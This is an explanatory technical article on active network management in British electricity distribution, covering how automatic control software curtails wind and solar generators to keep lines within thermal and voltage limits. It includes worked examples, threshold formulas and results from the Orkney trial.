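# Active network management: automatic curtailment of generators on electricity distribution networks

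## Why local networks run out of room for generators

Active network management (ANM) is automatic control that keeps an electricity network within its limits by adjusting generators, loads or equipment in near real time. In the most common arrangement, software monitors the power flowing along a line and reduces the output of nearby wind farms, solar parks or batteries when the flow nears the line's safe limit. Britain's first scheme has run on the Orkney Islands since 2009, and British network companies now routinely offer connections on these terms. They do so because many newer customers supply power to local networks, which engineers designed for customers who use it.

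### Reverse flow

A distribution network consists of the lines, cables and transformers that carry power from the national transmission grid to homes and businesses. In England and Wales it starts at 132,000 volts (132 kV) and steps down through 33 kV and 11 kV to the voltage at the wall socket; in Scotland it starts at 33 kV. A distribution network operator (DNO) owns and runs it. In *Active Power Flow Management to Facilitate Increased Connection*, a Strathclyde doctoral thesis with Orkney as its main case, Currie (2010) described most distribution networks as passive. They had few measuring instruments and little remote control, because power flowed one way and planners had allowed for the load when they designed them. Rural networks, with long single lines and scattered customers, had the least of both. Good wind sites are often in thinly populated areas, so developers wanted to connect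 large generators to some of the weakest lines.

A small generator helps such a network. If a district uses 8 megawatts (MW) and a local wind farm produces 3 MW, only 5 MW has to come in from the grid. If the wind farm produces 8 MW, the incoming line carries nothing. Above that, the surplus flows out to the grid and the load on the line rises again. The load depends on the difference between local generation and local demand, so a wind farm that relieves the line on a January evening may strain it on a windy night in June. Some equipment also copes less well with reverse flow. Currie notes that transformers with on-load tap changers (switches that adjust the voltage ratio while the transformer is running) do not always have the same capability in both directions.

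### Heat and voltage

Current heats the equipment it flows through in proportion to the square of the current, so 10% more current produces about 21% more heat. An overhead conductor expands as it warms and sags towards the ground, and the law requires a minimum clearance. In cables and transformers, too much heat damages the insulation. Engineers therefore give each component a thermal rating, the highest current it may carry continuously under assumed air temperature and weather. At a fixed voltage, current is roughly proportional to power, so engineers usually quote the rating in MW or megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are close enough to treat as equal here.

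Metal and oil take time to heat up, and ANM depends on this delay. A brief overload can be harmless even if the same overload would cause damage over an afternoon. Gemine, Ernst and Cornélusse (2016) point out in *Active network management for electrical distribution systems* that a conductor has several limits, depending on how large the excess current is and how long it lasts.

Voltage can run out before thermal capacity does. Power flows along a line from higher voltage to lower, so on a network without generators the voltage falls steadily with distance. The DNO compensates by sending power out at a fairly high voltage, so that the last customer still receives enough at times of heavy demand. A generator at the far end has to lift the voltage there in order to push power back up the line. When demand is low the voltage is already near the top of its legal range, and full output can take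 it over the top while the conductors are still cool. (The formula comes later, with the schemes that manage voltage.)

Currie lists one more constraint, fault level, which is the current that would flow into a short circuit. Circuit breakers must be able to interrupt this current. Curtailment does little to reduce it, because a spinning generator feeds a short circuit even at reduced output.

### Firm capacity and the worst case

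Components fail, and DNOs also take them out of service for repair. Engineers write N for the complete network and N-1 for the network with any one component out of service, and they plan for flows to stay within limits in both. The British security standard, Engineering Recommendation P2, is a rule about demand and sets the minimum that a DNO must restore within fixed times. Ofgem approved its eighth issue in *Distribution Code* (2023). The spare circuits that DNOs built for consumers also happen to give generators a second route for exporting power.

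Currie shows how planners calculated how much generation an area could hold. Two transformers, each rated at 30 MVA, feed an area whose demand varies between 5 and 30 MW. If one fails, the other can still carry 30 MW in either direction. The area can therefore hold 35 MW of generation, because local customers always use at least 5 MW and the remaining transformer can export the other 30 MW. A more cautious rule leaves out local demand and allows only 30 MW. Generators within the limit have firm connections, meaning that they may run at full output at any time, even with any one component out of service, and nobody needs to control them.

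For the same reason, the DNO also keeps each circuit below its rating when there are more than two. National Grid's *NGED Active Network Management Guidance* (2023), written for its distribution customers, gives an example with three parallel circuits, each rated at 12 MVA. The DNO limits each to 8 MVA. If one goes out of service, its 8 MVA divides equally between the other two, which then each carry their full 12 MVA.

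Under the older practice, planners therefore tested connections against a single case, with every generator at full output and demand at its minimum. Gemine and colleagues call this approach "fit and forget". Its advantage is that a connection that passes the test needs no monitoring afterwards, but it reserves network capacity all year for conditions that may be rare.

### How often does the worst case happen?

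Suppose two circuits, each able to carry 20 MW, link a district to the grid. The export limit is 20 MW, because one circuit must be able to carry all the exports if the other fails. Demand never falls below 5 MW, and wind farms totalling 25 MW already hold firm connections. At full output and minimum demand, the district exports 25 − 5 = 20 MW, which is the limit. A developer now applies to connect another 10 MW of wind. Worst-case exports would rise to 35 − 5 = 30 MW, 10 MW over the limit. Under the older practice, the developer must pay towards new equipment or withdraw the application.

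A simplified year illustrates how many hours are affected. In it, all the wind farms have the same wind, demand takes one of three values, and wind and demand vary independently. The table gives the resulting export with all 35 MW connected; a minus sign means the district is importing.

| Wind output (share of the year) | Demand 5 MW (20%) | Demand 10 MW (50%) | Demand 15 MW (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
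| 100% of capacity (10%) | 30 MW | 25 MW | 20 MW |
| 80% (10%) | 23 MW | 18 MW | 13 MW |
| 50% (20%) | 12.5 MW | 7.5 MW | 2.5 MW |
| 20% (40%) | 2 MW | −3 MW | −8 MW |
| Nil (20%) | −5 MW | −10 MW | −15 MW |

Only three of the fifteen combinations exceed the limit. Full wind with minimum demand occurs for 10% × 20% = 2% of the year, full wind with medium demand for 5%, and 80% wind with minimum demand for 2%. Together they account for 9% of the year, or about 790 hours.

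The excess in those hours is 10, 5 and 3 MW respectively, or about 4,500 megawatt-hours in total. The new wind farm could have produced about 31,500 megawatt-hours over the year. If it alone were curtailed to remove the whole excess, it would lose 14% of its energy and sell the other 86%, even though the network had no room for it under the worst-case test.

These inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. British winters are windier than summers and have higher demand, so high wind would coincide with low demand less often than if the two were independent. It also helps that wind farms some distance apart don't all peak at the same time. Solar parks could well be worse, since they all peak around midday in summer, when demand may be low. The room for generators also runs out as more connect. With a second 10 MW wind farm in the same table, the limit is exceeded for 20% of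 the year instead of 9%, and the energy to be cut roughly quadruples.

### Reinforce, or accept curtailment

One option for a developer who finds the network full is to pay for reinforcement. Alan Gooding, managing director of Smarter Grid Solutions, which installed the Orkney system, told The Engineer that this usually means larger pylons, heavier conductors, and bigger substations and transformers. Gooding had an alternative to sell, but complaints about the cost of reinforcement were common. Currie put the cost to a developer in the millions of pounds, enough to make some abandon their projects.

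The other way is a flexible, or non-firm, connection. The generator connects to the existing network and agrees to curtailment, a reduction below what it could produce, whenever network limits require it. National Grid gives the example of a 10 MVA generator on a circuit rated at 5 MVA. While local customers use 8 MVA, only 2 MVA leaves the district and the generator can run at full output. When their demand drops to 3 MVA, the outflow would reach 7 MVA, so the ANM system limits the generator to 8 MVA until demand rises again.

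DNOs don't normally pay for the lost energy. *The cost of active network management schemes at distribution level* (Kane and Ault, 2013) states that non-firm generators receive no compensation. The customer connects sooner and pays a lower connection charge, but bears the risk that curtailment exceeds the forecast. More recent British contracts partly limit that risk. According to UK Power Networks' *Curtailment and DERMS*, sites that applied after 1 April 2023 have a defined curtailment limit, and the DNO's right to curtail may end on an agreed date.

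The value of this bargain depends on how much reinforcement it avoids. Energy Systems Catapult's *Active Network Management (ANM)*, a paper on the benefits and risks that stakeholders see in these schemes, puts the total saving to connecting customers in the hundreds of millions of pounds. That figure covers connection charges but not the energy that those customers later fail to sell. Kane and Ault summarise a planning simulation that counted both the savings and the unsold energy. With a £700,000 control system, the modelled network needed two new circuits instead of four. This combination cost less than building all four, with electricity priced at £50 per megawatt-hour.

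Reinforcement and ANM can be combined, both across a network and over time. Electricity North West's *Flexible connections* describes both temporary and permanent flexible connections. Dan's guidance from the transmission side, *Active Network Management Schemes* (2015), accepts ANM either as a stopgap until reinforcement arrives or as a lasting solution where new equipment would cost more than a lifetime of curtailment. Dan also warns that ANM should not obscure the need for investment. The worked example supports this warning, since each further wind farm on the same two circuits has less to gain than the one before it.

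### Between the relay and the control room

A flexible connection is safe only if something reduces the generator's output in time. Distribution networks already had two forms of control, but neither is suitable for this.

Protection is the faster of the two. A protection relay is a device that measures current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a fallen conductor or a short circuit in a cable. Electricity North West's *Protection for 132kV, 33kV and 11/6.6kV Systems* (2023) requires the main protection to operate within 200 milliseconds for most faults at 132 and 33 kV, and allows about a second for a fault on an 11 kV line close to its substation. Protection has to be fast because fault currents do damage almost at once. When the breaker opens, everything behind it loses power. DNOs set the relays that detect short circuits to operate only at currents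 above ordinary heavy load, so a line can run somewhat over its thermal rating without any of them operating.

Manual control is relatively slow. Operators in a control room see measurements and work switches through a telecontrol system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The planning standard in SSE Power Distribution's *Distribution Planning* (2006) treats restoration within 15 minutes as achievable with remote control or automatic switching, and allows three hours where staff must drive to the switches. An operator could occasionally turn down one wind farm by telephone, but doing so for a dozen wind farms every time the wind picks up would be much harder.

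*Using dynamic optimal power flow to inform the design and operation* (Gill, Ault and Kockar, 2013) puts ANM's response time at several seconds to several tens of seconds, between those of protection and SCADA-based control. National Grid gives a generator 30 seconds by default to comply with an instruction. This is usually fast enough for a line that is gradually warming, but far too slow for a short circuit.

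Protection operates independently of the ANM system. The relays take their own measurements and open their own breakers, so a short circuit still trips the breaker if the ANM software fails or sends the wrong command.

When a circuit fails, the remaining one may be overloaded until ANM curtails the generators. In the worked example, 30 MW of export is split evenly between two circuits that can each carry 20 MW continuously. If one trips, the other has to carry all 30 MW. A DNO confident that ANM would remove the extra 10 MW before the conductor overheated could let the generators run freely until a circuit tripped. Dan allows short-term ratings to be used in this way if they take account of the full delay in the control system, but cautions that ANM schemes do not necessarily meet protection standards, so a malfunction could put equipment at risk. National Grid's distribution business instead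 curtails generators in advance, to a level the network can survive if a circuit fails. In the example, curtailing in advance accounts for all 790 hours of the new wind farm's curtailment, except any when a circuit is actually out of service.

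## How the control loop keeps a line within its thermal limit

An ANM system works in a loop. It measures the network, calculates how much each generator may produce, sends out setpoints (the maximum outputs it currently allows), and measures again to check that the flow has come down. Hood's *Requirements for Load Management Schemes* (2023) divides this work into detection, calculation, instruction, actuation and recording. The document is company policy at National Grid Electricity Distribution (NGED), the DNO for the English Midlands, the south-west and south Wales. A companion standard, Hood's *Requirements for Category B Load Management Schemes that utilise Full Pre-event Curtailment* (2023), gives the response times for ANM.

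### From measurement to setpoint

Detection starts at the constraint point, the line or transformer whose limit the flow reaches first. An instrument there measures the current or power and its direction. Hood's ANM standard also accepts voltage, weather, load forecasts and circuit breaker positions as inputs. Breaker positions matter because power takes another route when a breaker opens, so a wind farm that had no effect on a line may start to load it. On Orkney, the network operator SSEN divides the network into zones that represent constraint points, and the ANM system receives real-time measurements from several places.

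In the simplest case, the controller subtracts the target flow from the measured flow. If 18.5 MW is flowing along a line and the target is 17 MW, the generators behind it must produce 1.5 MW less. Currie, whose Strathclyde research led to the Orkney scheme, has the controller subtract this reduction from what a generator is producing at that moment, so a 10 MW wind farm running at 6 MW gets a setpoint of 4.5 MW. Subtracting it from the farm's rated capacity would give a setpoint of 8.5 MW, which would not reduce its output. If one generator can't supply the whole reduction, the controller passes the remainder to the next in an agreed order. A generator that is switched off still receives a setpoint of zero, because otherwise it could start up and use the capacity that the others had just freed.

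The subtraction assumes that each megawatt cut at the wind farm takes a megawatt off the line. Apart from losses, that is true where the line is the only way out. Where power can leave by two routes, part of the reduction appears on the other one. Engineers express this with a sensitivity factor, the change in flow at a constraint point for each megawatt of change at a given generator:

sensitivity factor = change in flow at the constraint point ÷ change in the generator's output

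To take 1.5 MW off a line using a generator with a factor of 0.5, the controller has to cut 3 MW. With a factor of 0.1, it would have to cut 15 MW, which wastes a lot of energy for a small reduction in flow. The factor also changes with the state of the network. When two identical circuits share a wind farm's output equally, the farm's factor is 0.5 for each circuit. If one circuit trips, the factor for the other becomes 1. Currie includes a multiplier of this kind in the calculation. Where one generator affects several constraint points, the controller applies the largest reduction that any of them needs.

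Under Hood's ANM standard, NGED's software compares the present flows with the ratings of the network as it stands, and repeats the comparison for the loss of each circuit and each busbar (the conductor in a substation that joins several circuits). It must also leave room for credible changes in generation and demand. The DNO can work out a table or formula in advance for a simple network, but a complicated one needs a load-flow calculation, which solves for the flows in all the circuits together.

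NGED allows five minutes after a change in load or network arrangement for the curtailment to meet all these tests. The software then checks that the reduction was sufficient and orders more if necessary. Because NGED curtails in advance, the remaining circuits should stay within their ratings when one trips, and the five minutes are used to prepare for the next fault. A gust can arrive within seconds, but the allowance for credible changes covers it.

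### From setpoint to circuit breaker

NGED installs a control panel at the generator's site. The panel passes on the setpoint as an electrical signal, for example a direct current of between 4 and 20 milliamps. If 4 milliamps represents zero and 20 represents 10 MW, a setpoint of 4.5 MW is sent as 11.2 milliamps. The panel has up to four of these outputs, for upper and lower limits on real power and on reactive power, which matters mainly for voltage.

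The customer is responsible for reducing the generator's output. A wind farm's control system, for example, might turn the blades out of the wind or stop some of the turbines. According to Hood, NGED typically agrees a maximum response time of 10 or 30 seconds, depending on the type of plant. If the output is still too high after that, the panel closes the Stage 1 contact, and the customer must reduce output to a level fixed beforehand, again typically within 10 or 30 seconds. If the customer doesn't, the panel closes the Stage 2 contact, and the customer's equipment must trip the generator, normally within one second. A wind farm on 30-second terms that responds only to Stage 2 could therefore run above its setpoint for about 61 seconds, plus the time the signals take.

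The Strathclyde design escalates in similar steps. A small controller at the wind farm compares the output with the setpoint after a fixed time. If the output is too high, the controller orders the wind farm to reduce it to zero, and if the wind farm still produces power, the controller opens the circuit breaker. Currie used programmable logic controllers, which are industrial computers that run fixed rules and that DNOs already trusted in substations.

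The last step in the cycle is recording. Hood requires the system to report its setpoints, measurements and alarms to NGED's central control system, together with the reason for each curtailment. An owner who has lost a night's output will want to know whether the line was full or a communications link had failed, and the output figures alone would not show which. NGED also needs the records for its regulator and to assess whether the scheme is working economically.

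### Why the controller acts below the limit

Some time passes between a measurement and the reduction that follows from it, and the flow can go on rising throughout. The controller therefore has to act early. The gap that it leaves below the true limit is the operating margin:

operating margin = fastest credible rise in flow × total delay

Flow on the line rises fastest when every generator behind it increases output at its maximum rate while local demand falls at its maximum rate, because the two rates add together. The total delay runs from when the flow crosses the threshold to when the order takes effect.

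For example, a line might have a limit of 20 MW and a power flow that rises by at most 0.05 MW per second, or 3 MW a minute. This rate is plausible for the district in the earlier worked example, where 35 MW of wind rising by 5% a minute adds 1.75 MW and 15 MW of demand falling by 5% a minute adds 0.75 MW. If it takes 5 seconds to measure, calculate and send an order, and a generator needs 30 seconds to reduce its output but only 1 second to trip, the total delay is 35 seconds for a trim (an order to reduce output) and 6 seconds for a trip.

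- Trim threshold: 20 − (0.05 × 35) = 18.25 MW
- Trip threshold: 20 − (0.05 × 6) = 19.7 MW

The trip threshold can sit much closer to the limit because a circuit breaker opens faster than a wind farm reduces its output. However, measuring both margins from the limit can cause the controller to disconnect a generator that is responding correctly. If the flow passes 18.25 MW and keeps rising at the fastest rate, it reaches 19.7 MW after 29 seconds, and the controller sends the trip order six seconds before the trim was due to take effect. Currie avoids this by stacking the margins, so that the trim margin starts from the trip threshold. In the example, this lowers the trim threshold to 19.7 − 1.75 = 17.95 MW, which reduces needless trips but leaves another 0.3 MW of the line unused.

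Currie's full design has four thresholds for the generators under ANM control. In ascending order towards the line's limit, they are for releasing generators after a curtailment, trimming their output, tripping them one at a time and tripping them all. The trips respond to the flow on the line, so they can operate even when every generator has followed its setpoint. This could happen if generators outside the scheme increased their output faster than the controlled ones could reduce theirs.

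For the trim margin, Currie splits the delay in two. If *u* is the fastest rise caused by uncontrolled generators and falling demand, and *c* is the rate at which the controlled generators can change their output, the margin is:

trim margin = (*u* + *c*) × *t*₁ + (*u* − *c*) × *t*₂

During *t*₁ the order has not yet reached the controlled generators, and in the worst case their output is rising with everything else. During *t*₂ their output falls and offsets part of the rise. Generators that change output faster therefore reduce the margin needed, as long as *t*₂ is longer than *t*₁.

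Currie applied the equations to a simplified model of the Orkney network, allowing 2 seconds to measure and process, 1 second to trip, 10 seconds before a generator starts to reduce its output, and 30 seconds for the reduction. The table gives the resulting thresholds as a share of rated capacity, for controlled generators that can change their output by 10% a minute.

| Fastest change in other generation and in demand, per minute | Trip all | Trip one at a time | Trim | Release |
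|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 98.8% | 97.7% | 85.0% | 76.3% |
| 20% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 69.2% | 53.3% |
| 40% | 95.9% | 91.7% | 37.6% | 7.2% |

The scheme in the bottom row would be impractical, since generators would stay curtailed until the line was almost empty. Currie examined records from the wind farm later used in the Orkney trial. Over three windy days, its average output rose by at most about 5% of rated capacity from one minute to the next, and the typical change was less than 0.1%. This supports the lower rates in the top row, although one-minute averages hide shorter jumps and three days are a small sample. The equations also assume that every generator rises at its maximum rate at the same moment, which is unlikely for wind farms several miles apart. Currie accepts that this can make the margins excessive, and proposes margins that vary with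 the actual or forecast behaviour of the generators.

A DNO has no reason of its own to choose narrow margins, because it carries the risk of an overload while the generators carry the cost of curtailment. The University of Strathclyde's *Economic and environmental benefits from adoption of active power network management scheme* explains that margins that are too narrow put the network at risk, while wide ones keep generators from using available capacity. In 2011, the university patented the method for calculating the thresholds.

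### How fast did a real wind farm respond?

The delay in these formulas was an assumption until the Strathclyde researchers tried the system on a wind farm in Orkney. They put one controller at a constraint point and another at the wind farm's substation. A real overload might not have occurred during the trial, so they scaled up the measured current to make the controller act.

The messages were quick. In five tests in light wind, the wind farm's control system registered a new setpoint 4 to 8 seconds after the central controller had issued it. The physical response in strong wind was much slower, as Currie's measurements show:

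| Change in setpoint (share of rated output) | Delay before output moved | Time to ramp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.6% to 84% | 40 s | 33 s | 73 s |
| 84% to 80% | 80 s | 50 s | 130 s |
| 80% to 77.3% | 30 s | 35 s | 65 s |
| 77.3% to 73.3% | 20 s | 90 s | 110 s |
| 73.3% to 80% | 50 s | 100 s | 150 s |
| 80% to 86.6% | 40 s | 110 s | 150 s |

Currie, Ault and colleagues (2008), in *Actively Managing Wind Farm Power Output*, conclude that wind farms can be kept within a network's thermal limits, subject to operating margins, which can be large. With a delay of 130 seconds, the illustrative line would need a margin of 0.05 × 130 = 6.5 MW, about a third of its capacity. The slowest reduction was also a small one, only 4% of the wind farm's rating. Once the wind farm's output began to move, it changed by 3 to 5% a minute, so going from full output to half would take at least ten minutes.

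Nobody had adjusted this wind farm for the purpose, and Currie expected changes to its control system to make it respond faster. Under NGED's later terms, such changes would be a condition of connecting, because a wind farm that responded as slowly as this one would miss the 30-second deadline every time and go straight to Stage 1. The trial didn't test tripping, so it gives no measured value for the shorter of the two delays.

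### What the margin costs in energy

A margin has no effect while the line is lightly loaded, but it increases curtailment in the hours when the line would otherwise be full or nearly so. In the invented year from the earlier example, the new wind farm lost 14% of its energy to a 20 MW export limit. If the controller starts to trim at 18.25 MW, the share of the year with curtailment rises from 9% to 12%, and the lost energy rises from about 4,500 to 6,000 megawatt-hours, or 19% of what the wind farm could have produced. A margin of less than 9% of the line's capacity therefore increases the loss by a third. The actual loss would be slightly higher, because the controller brings the flow below the trim threshold and holds it there for a while.

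Currie found a much smaller effect on a model of a typical rural network connected to the grid by two 30 MVA transformers. With delays of 15 seconds to one minute, the margin ranged from 1.5 to 6 MVA. The last megawatt of controlled generation produced 2,366 megawatt-hours a year with the smallest margin and 2,333 with the largest, or 1.4% less. The margin made a difference in fewer hours because the model combined several kinds of generation, which don't all peak together.

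The effect of the margin on revenue is less clear because Currie's figures are inconsistent. For the worst-affected generator, a 7 MW marine plant, Currie puts the revenue lost to curtailment at £8,352 a year with the smallest margin and £59,460 with the largest, a difference of about £51,000. Yet the plant's calculated revenue differs by only about £10,000 between the two cases. The energy results fit the £10,000 difference better. Either way, the plant remained profitable on Currie's assumptions that every generator obeyed its setpoints and that half-hourly averages were detailed enough.

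### Releasing the generators without oscillation

When the wind drops or demand picks up, the controller should let the generators increase their output again. The simplest rule, releasing them as soon as the flow falls below the trim threshold, causes what engineers call hunting, in which output repeatedly rises and falls even though wind and demand haven't changed. For example, the controller orders a trim at 18.3 MW. The flow falls to 18.2 MW, the controller cancels the order, and the flow returns to 18.3 MW. The cycle repeats for as long as the line is nearly full.

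The usual solution is a dead band, a range of flows in which the controller leaves the setpoints unchanged. Currie sets a release threshold below the trim threshold and aims each trim at this lower level. The width of the band is calculated as before, with a delay that includes the shortest acceptable time between a release and the next trim. If processing takes 2 seconds and that shortest time is 20 seconds, the example line needs a band of 0.05 MW/s × 22 s = 1.1 MW. The controller trims at 18.25 MW and releases nothing until the flow is below 17.15 MW.

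A dead band can't prevent oscillation if the controller acts again before its last order has taken effect. Suppose the flow is 17 MW, 1.25 MW below the trim threshold, and the controller releases 1.25 MW to one wind farm. If this wind farm is as slow as the one in the trial, its output will have hardly changed 20 seconds later. The instrument still reads 17 MW, so the controller releases another 1.25 MW to a second wind farm. Two minutes later both have responded and the flow is 19.5 MW, which is 1.25 MW above the trim threshold and 0.2 MW short of a trip.

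Currie's controller therefore waits until the flow has stayed below the release threshold for a set time. It then measures the room available, offers it to one generator, and waits again before recalculating. It also ignores brief peaks above the trim threshold, so that one gust doesn't start a curtailment. The waiting time this filtering requires adds to the total delay, which makes the operating margin larger.

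A higher setpoint doesn't guarantee a higher output. During the trial, the controller once raised the wind farm's setpoint just as the wind was falling, and the output took about ten minutes to come near the new maximum. If the controller had given the unused capacity to another generator in the meantime, it would have had to take it back when the wind returned.

Generators that can change output quickly in both directions allow a higher trim threshold but require a lower release threshold. In Currie's calmest scenario, raising their maximum rate from 5% to 40% a minute moves the trim threshold up from 92.5% to 95.1% of capacity, because they can reduce output faster. It also moves the release threshold down from 88.2% to 86.0%, because they can fill the line faster after a release. Currie suggests limiting how fast they may increase output after a trim, while still requiring them to reduce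 it quickly.

Recovery from a trip takes longer. The local controller recloses the breaker after a delay but holds the generator at zero output and checks that it is producing nothing. The central controller begins to raise the setpoint only after this check, reviewing it at intervals of, for example, five minutes. If the generator produces power when it should be at zero, the breaker opens again and stays open until a further reset. If all the generators trip, they return one after another so that they don't all load the line again at once.

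### Curtailing before a fault or after it

All of these thresholds depend on a limit, which the DNO has to choose when two circuits run in parallel. Suppose two circuits, each rated at 30 MVA, carry the exports from a district. If the DNO curtails in advance, it holds the total to 30 MVA, and each circuit carries 15 MVA. When one trips, the other takes the full 30 MVA and no generator has to reduce its output. If the DNO curtails only after a circuit trips, it can let the total rise to 60 MVA. When one trips, the other then carries twice its rated current, which produces four times the heat, until the generators have shed 30 MVA.

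An ANM loop with a response time of 10 or 30 seconds is too slow for an overload of that size. NGED instead uses intertripping, in which equipment that detects the loss of a circuit sends a signal straight to a circuit breaker at the generator. *Requirements for Category A Load Management Schemes* (Hood, 2020) requires the whole action to finish within 300 milliseconds of the triggering event and allows no overload to last longer than 500 milliseconds. If the customer's breaker fails to open, NGED's breaker must open within a second. The standard calls for relays and communication links of the quality used for protection, whereas an ANM scheme may also use ordinary licensed radio or a satellite link.

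The extra expense allows much more generation to connect. In Currie's example of a district with two 30 MVA transformers, the worst-case test allowed 35 MW. With curtailment in advance, up to 60 MW could run at full output when demand is highest, with 30 MW supplying local customers and 30 MW exported. With curtailment after a fault, the figure is 90 MW. Currie divides this into 35 MW of firm generation, 30 MW that trips when a circuit is lost, and 25 MW that the controller regulates in real time. These are upper limits, and the last generators to connect would be curtailed for much of the year.

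The difference in lost energy can be even larger, because windy days are more common than faults. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the generators in this district could export 45 MW for 500 hours a year. Holding them to 30 MW would lose 7,500 megawatt-hours a year. Curtailing only after a fault would lose 15 MW while a circuit was out of service, or 720 megawatt-hours during a two-day repair in windy weather. In practice the loss after a fault would be higher, because an intertrip disconnects whole generators even when removing part of their output would be enough.

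However, curtailment after a fault depends on the trip signal arriving. If it doesn't, the remaining circuit is heavily overloaded, and any overload protection on it may disconnect that circuit as well, leaving the district without a connection to the grid. A scheme that curtails in advance has already reduced output when the fault occurs. Tripping also removes generation from the national system in a fraction of a second. Hood's general policy allows a sudden change of no more than 300 MW across all of NGED's areas, unless the national system operator has agreed to more.

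If one of two circuits trips while exports are 36 MVA, the other is 20% over its rating and produces 44% more heat than it would at that rating. An overhead line can probably withstand this for the half-minute it takes to trim the generators' output. Gill and colleagues point out that a line's rating could rise for short periods if the line then carried less for long enough to cool. NGED already uses a little of this tolerance. Its ANM software applies a separate post-fault rating to overhead lines when it tests the network against the next fault, so the exports it permits needn't match the continuous rating.

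Currie's design for Orkney combines the two approaches. While both circuits are in service, the controller trims generators to keep the flow on each circuit below its threshold. It monitors the circuits separately, so if one trips and the flow on the other suddenly rises past the trip thresholds, the controller disconnects generators without waiting for a trim.

NGED's standards also limit how much generation may depend on the software. For ANM schemes, Hood says planners must assume that the ANM system is switched off while every circuit is in service. In that state, no overhead line may carry more than 110% of its normal rating, and no other equipment more than 125%. If the two 30 MVA circuits are overhead lines, the generators behind them may have a total export capacity of at most 66 MVA, although the ANM system will normally hold them to about half of that. For intertripping schemes,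 Hood permits no overload in the same test, so the maximum is 60 MVA.

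## Voltage limits, meshed networks and more complex calculation

The control loop described so far keeps a line from overheating, but on long rural lines voltage often reaches its limit first. A controller can also hold voltage down by curtailing generators, and it has two other methods available. The choice of which generator to curtail matters much more for voltage than for overheating.

### Voltage rise on an 11 kV feeder

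A feeder is a line that runs out from a substation to serve customers along its route. A generator at the far end that sends power back towards the substation raises the voltage at its own site by about

ΔV ≈ (*P* × *R* + *Q* × *X*) ÷ *V*

Here *P* is the real power flowing back along the line, *R* is the line's resistance and *V* is its nominal voltage. *X* is the line's reactance, the opposition to alternating current caused by the magnetic field around the conductors. *Q* is reactive power (in MVAr), which flows back and forth in every cycle without delivering net energy. *Q* is positive when the generator exports reactive power and negative when the generator absorbs it.

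For example, an 11 kV feeder might have a resistance of 1.5 ohms and a reactance of 1.0 ohm. If a wind farm at the far end sends 4 MW and no reactive power back along it, the voltage rises by 4,000,000 × 1.5 ÷ 11,000 = 545 volts, or 5.0%. If the wind farm also absorbs 1.3 MVAr, the rise falls by 1,300,000 × 1.0 ÷ 11,000 = 118 volts, to 427 volts, or 3.9%. If customers next to the wind farm use 1 MW, only 3 MW travels back along the feeder, and the rise without reactive power is 409 volts.

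The same 4 MW on a 33 kV line of equal resistance would raise the voltage by only 0.55%, which is one reason larger wind farms connect at 33 kV. Resistance increases with the length of a feeder but the thermal rating doesn't, so voltage is more likely to be the limit on longer feeders.

The Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002 set the legal voltage range in Britain. Between 1 kV and 132 kV, the voltage must stay within 6% of its declared value, so an 11 kV supply may vary from 10.34 to 11.66 kV. At the wall socket, the voltage may be up to 10% above or 6% below 230 volts, a range of 216 to 253 volts. The small transformers that serve houses normally work at a fixed ratio, so a 5% rise on the 11 kV feeder also reaches customers' sockets.

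A 5% rise would be within the legal limit if the feeder started at 11 kV, but DNOs often start it higher to keep the voltage up for distant customers. If the substation sends out power at 11.2 kV, the wind farm raises the voltage at the far end to 11.745 kV, about 85 volts above the limit.

### Tap changers, reactive power or curtailment

Any one of three changes would remove those 85 volts:

| Remedy | Amount needed | Side effect |
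|---|---|---|
| Lower the substation voltage with a tap changer | 85 volts | Voltage falls on every feeder from that transformer |
| Absorb reactive power at the wind farm | 0.94 MVAr | About 3% more current in the line |
| Curtail the wind farm | 0.63 MW | The wind farm loses 16% of its output |

The tap changer wastes no wind energy, but it moves in steps and also changes the voltage for customers on other feeders. A step might be 1.5%, or 165 volts. If the voltage on another feeder from the same substation drops by 800 volts before it reaches the last customer, one step down takes that customer from 10.40 to about 10.24 kV, below the legal minimum.

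Absorbing reactive power mainly affects the feeder in question. Its effect on voltage depends on the ratio of the feeder's resistance to its reactance. On the example feeder, one MVAr changes the voltage by 91 volts and one MW by 136 volts. Underground cables have more resistance relative to their reactance than overhead lines do, so reactive power has less effect on their voltage. The extra current also heats the line and increases losses, and the reactive power usually has to come from the grid upstream.

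Curtailment always works if the generator is causing the voltage rise, but it directly wastes energy, unlike changing tap positions or adjusting reactive power. Controllers that can use all three methods therefore tend to curtail last. *Algorithm Selection for Power Flow Management* (King, 2016) describes a design by Alnaser and Ochoa that adjusts tap positions and reactive power together with generator output. In a case where voltage limited exports, using the two additional controls significantly reduced curtailment. A DNO can also buy equipment that absorbs reactive power, such as a static VAr compensator. Kane and Ault summarise a comparison in which a scheme without curtailment needed a larger compensator. Leaving the compensator out reduced losses and investment but increased curtailment.

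At least one British DNO has run this kind of coordination on a real network. National Grid's *Trialling and Demonstrating the SVO Method* describes a trial by Western Power Distribution (now NGED). Central software took data from the company's network management system, calculated the best target voltages and sent them to substations in the trial area. The software controlled voltages at the DNO's own substations, not the output of generators, so the trial isn't evidence about automatic curtailment.

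### Why location matters more for voltage

A megawatt generated at the far end of the example feeder raises the voltage there by 136 volts. A megawatt from a generator halfway along passes through half the resistance on its way to the substation, so it raises the voltage at the far end by only 68 volts. To remove the excess 85 volts, the controller could cut 0.63 MW at the far end or 1.25 MW at the halfway point. Cutting a generator beside the substation would barely lower the voltage at the far end. If the problem were an overheated cable at the substation end, cutting a megawatt from any of the three generators would help about equally.

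*Assessment of the last-in-first out principle of access for managing the connection* (Danzerl, Gill and colleagues, 2017) simulated a year on an 11 kV feeder with 4.3 km of urban cable and 13.2 km of rural overhead line. The simulated feeder had a 10 MW wind farm near the substation, a 3 MW one in the middle and a 1 MW one in a weak part of the network further out. When priority for using the feeder ran outwards from the substation, the three wind farms lost 34.65% of their available energy. Reversing the order raised the loss to 67.54% and halved total production from 36.1 to 17.9 gigawatt-hours.

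A wind farm in the middle can raise the voltage at its own site to the limit. If the farm near the substation then adds any power, it would push the voltage at the middle site over the limit, even though the voltage near the substation is within it. When Danzerl and colleagues moved the middle farm ahead of the large one and left the smallest last, the middle farm gained 7 gigawatt-hours and the large one lost 19.

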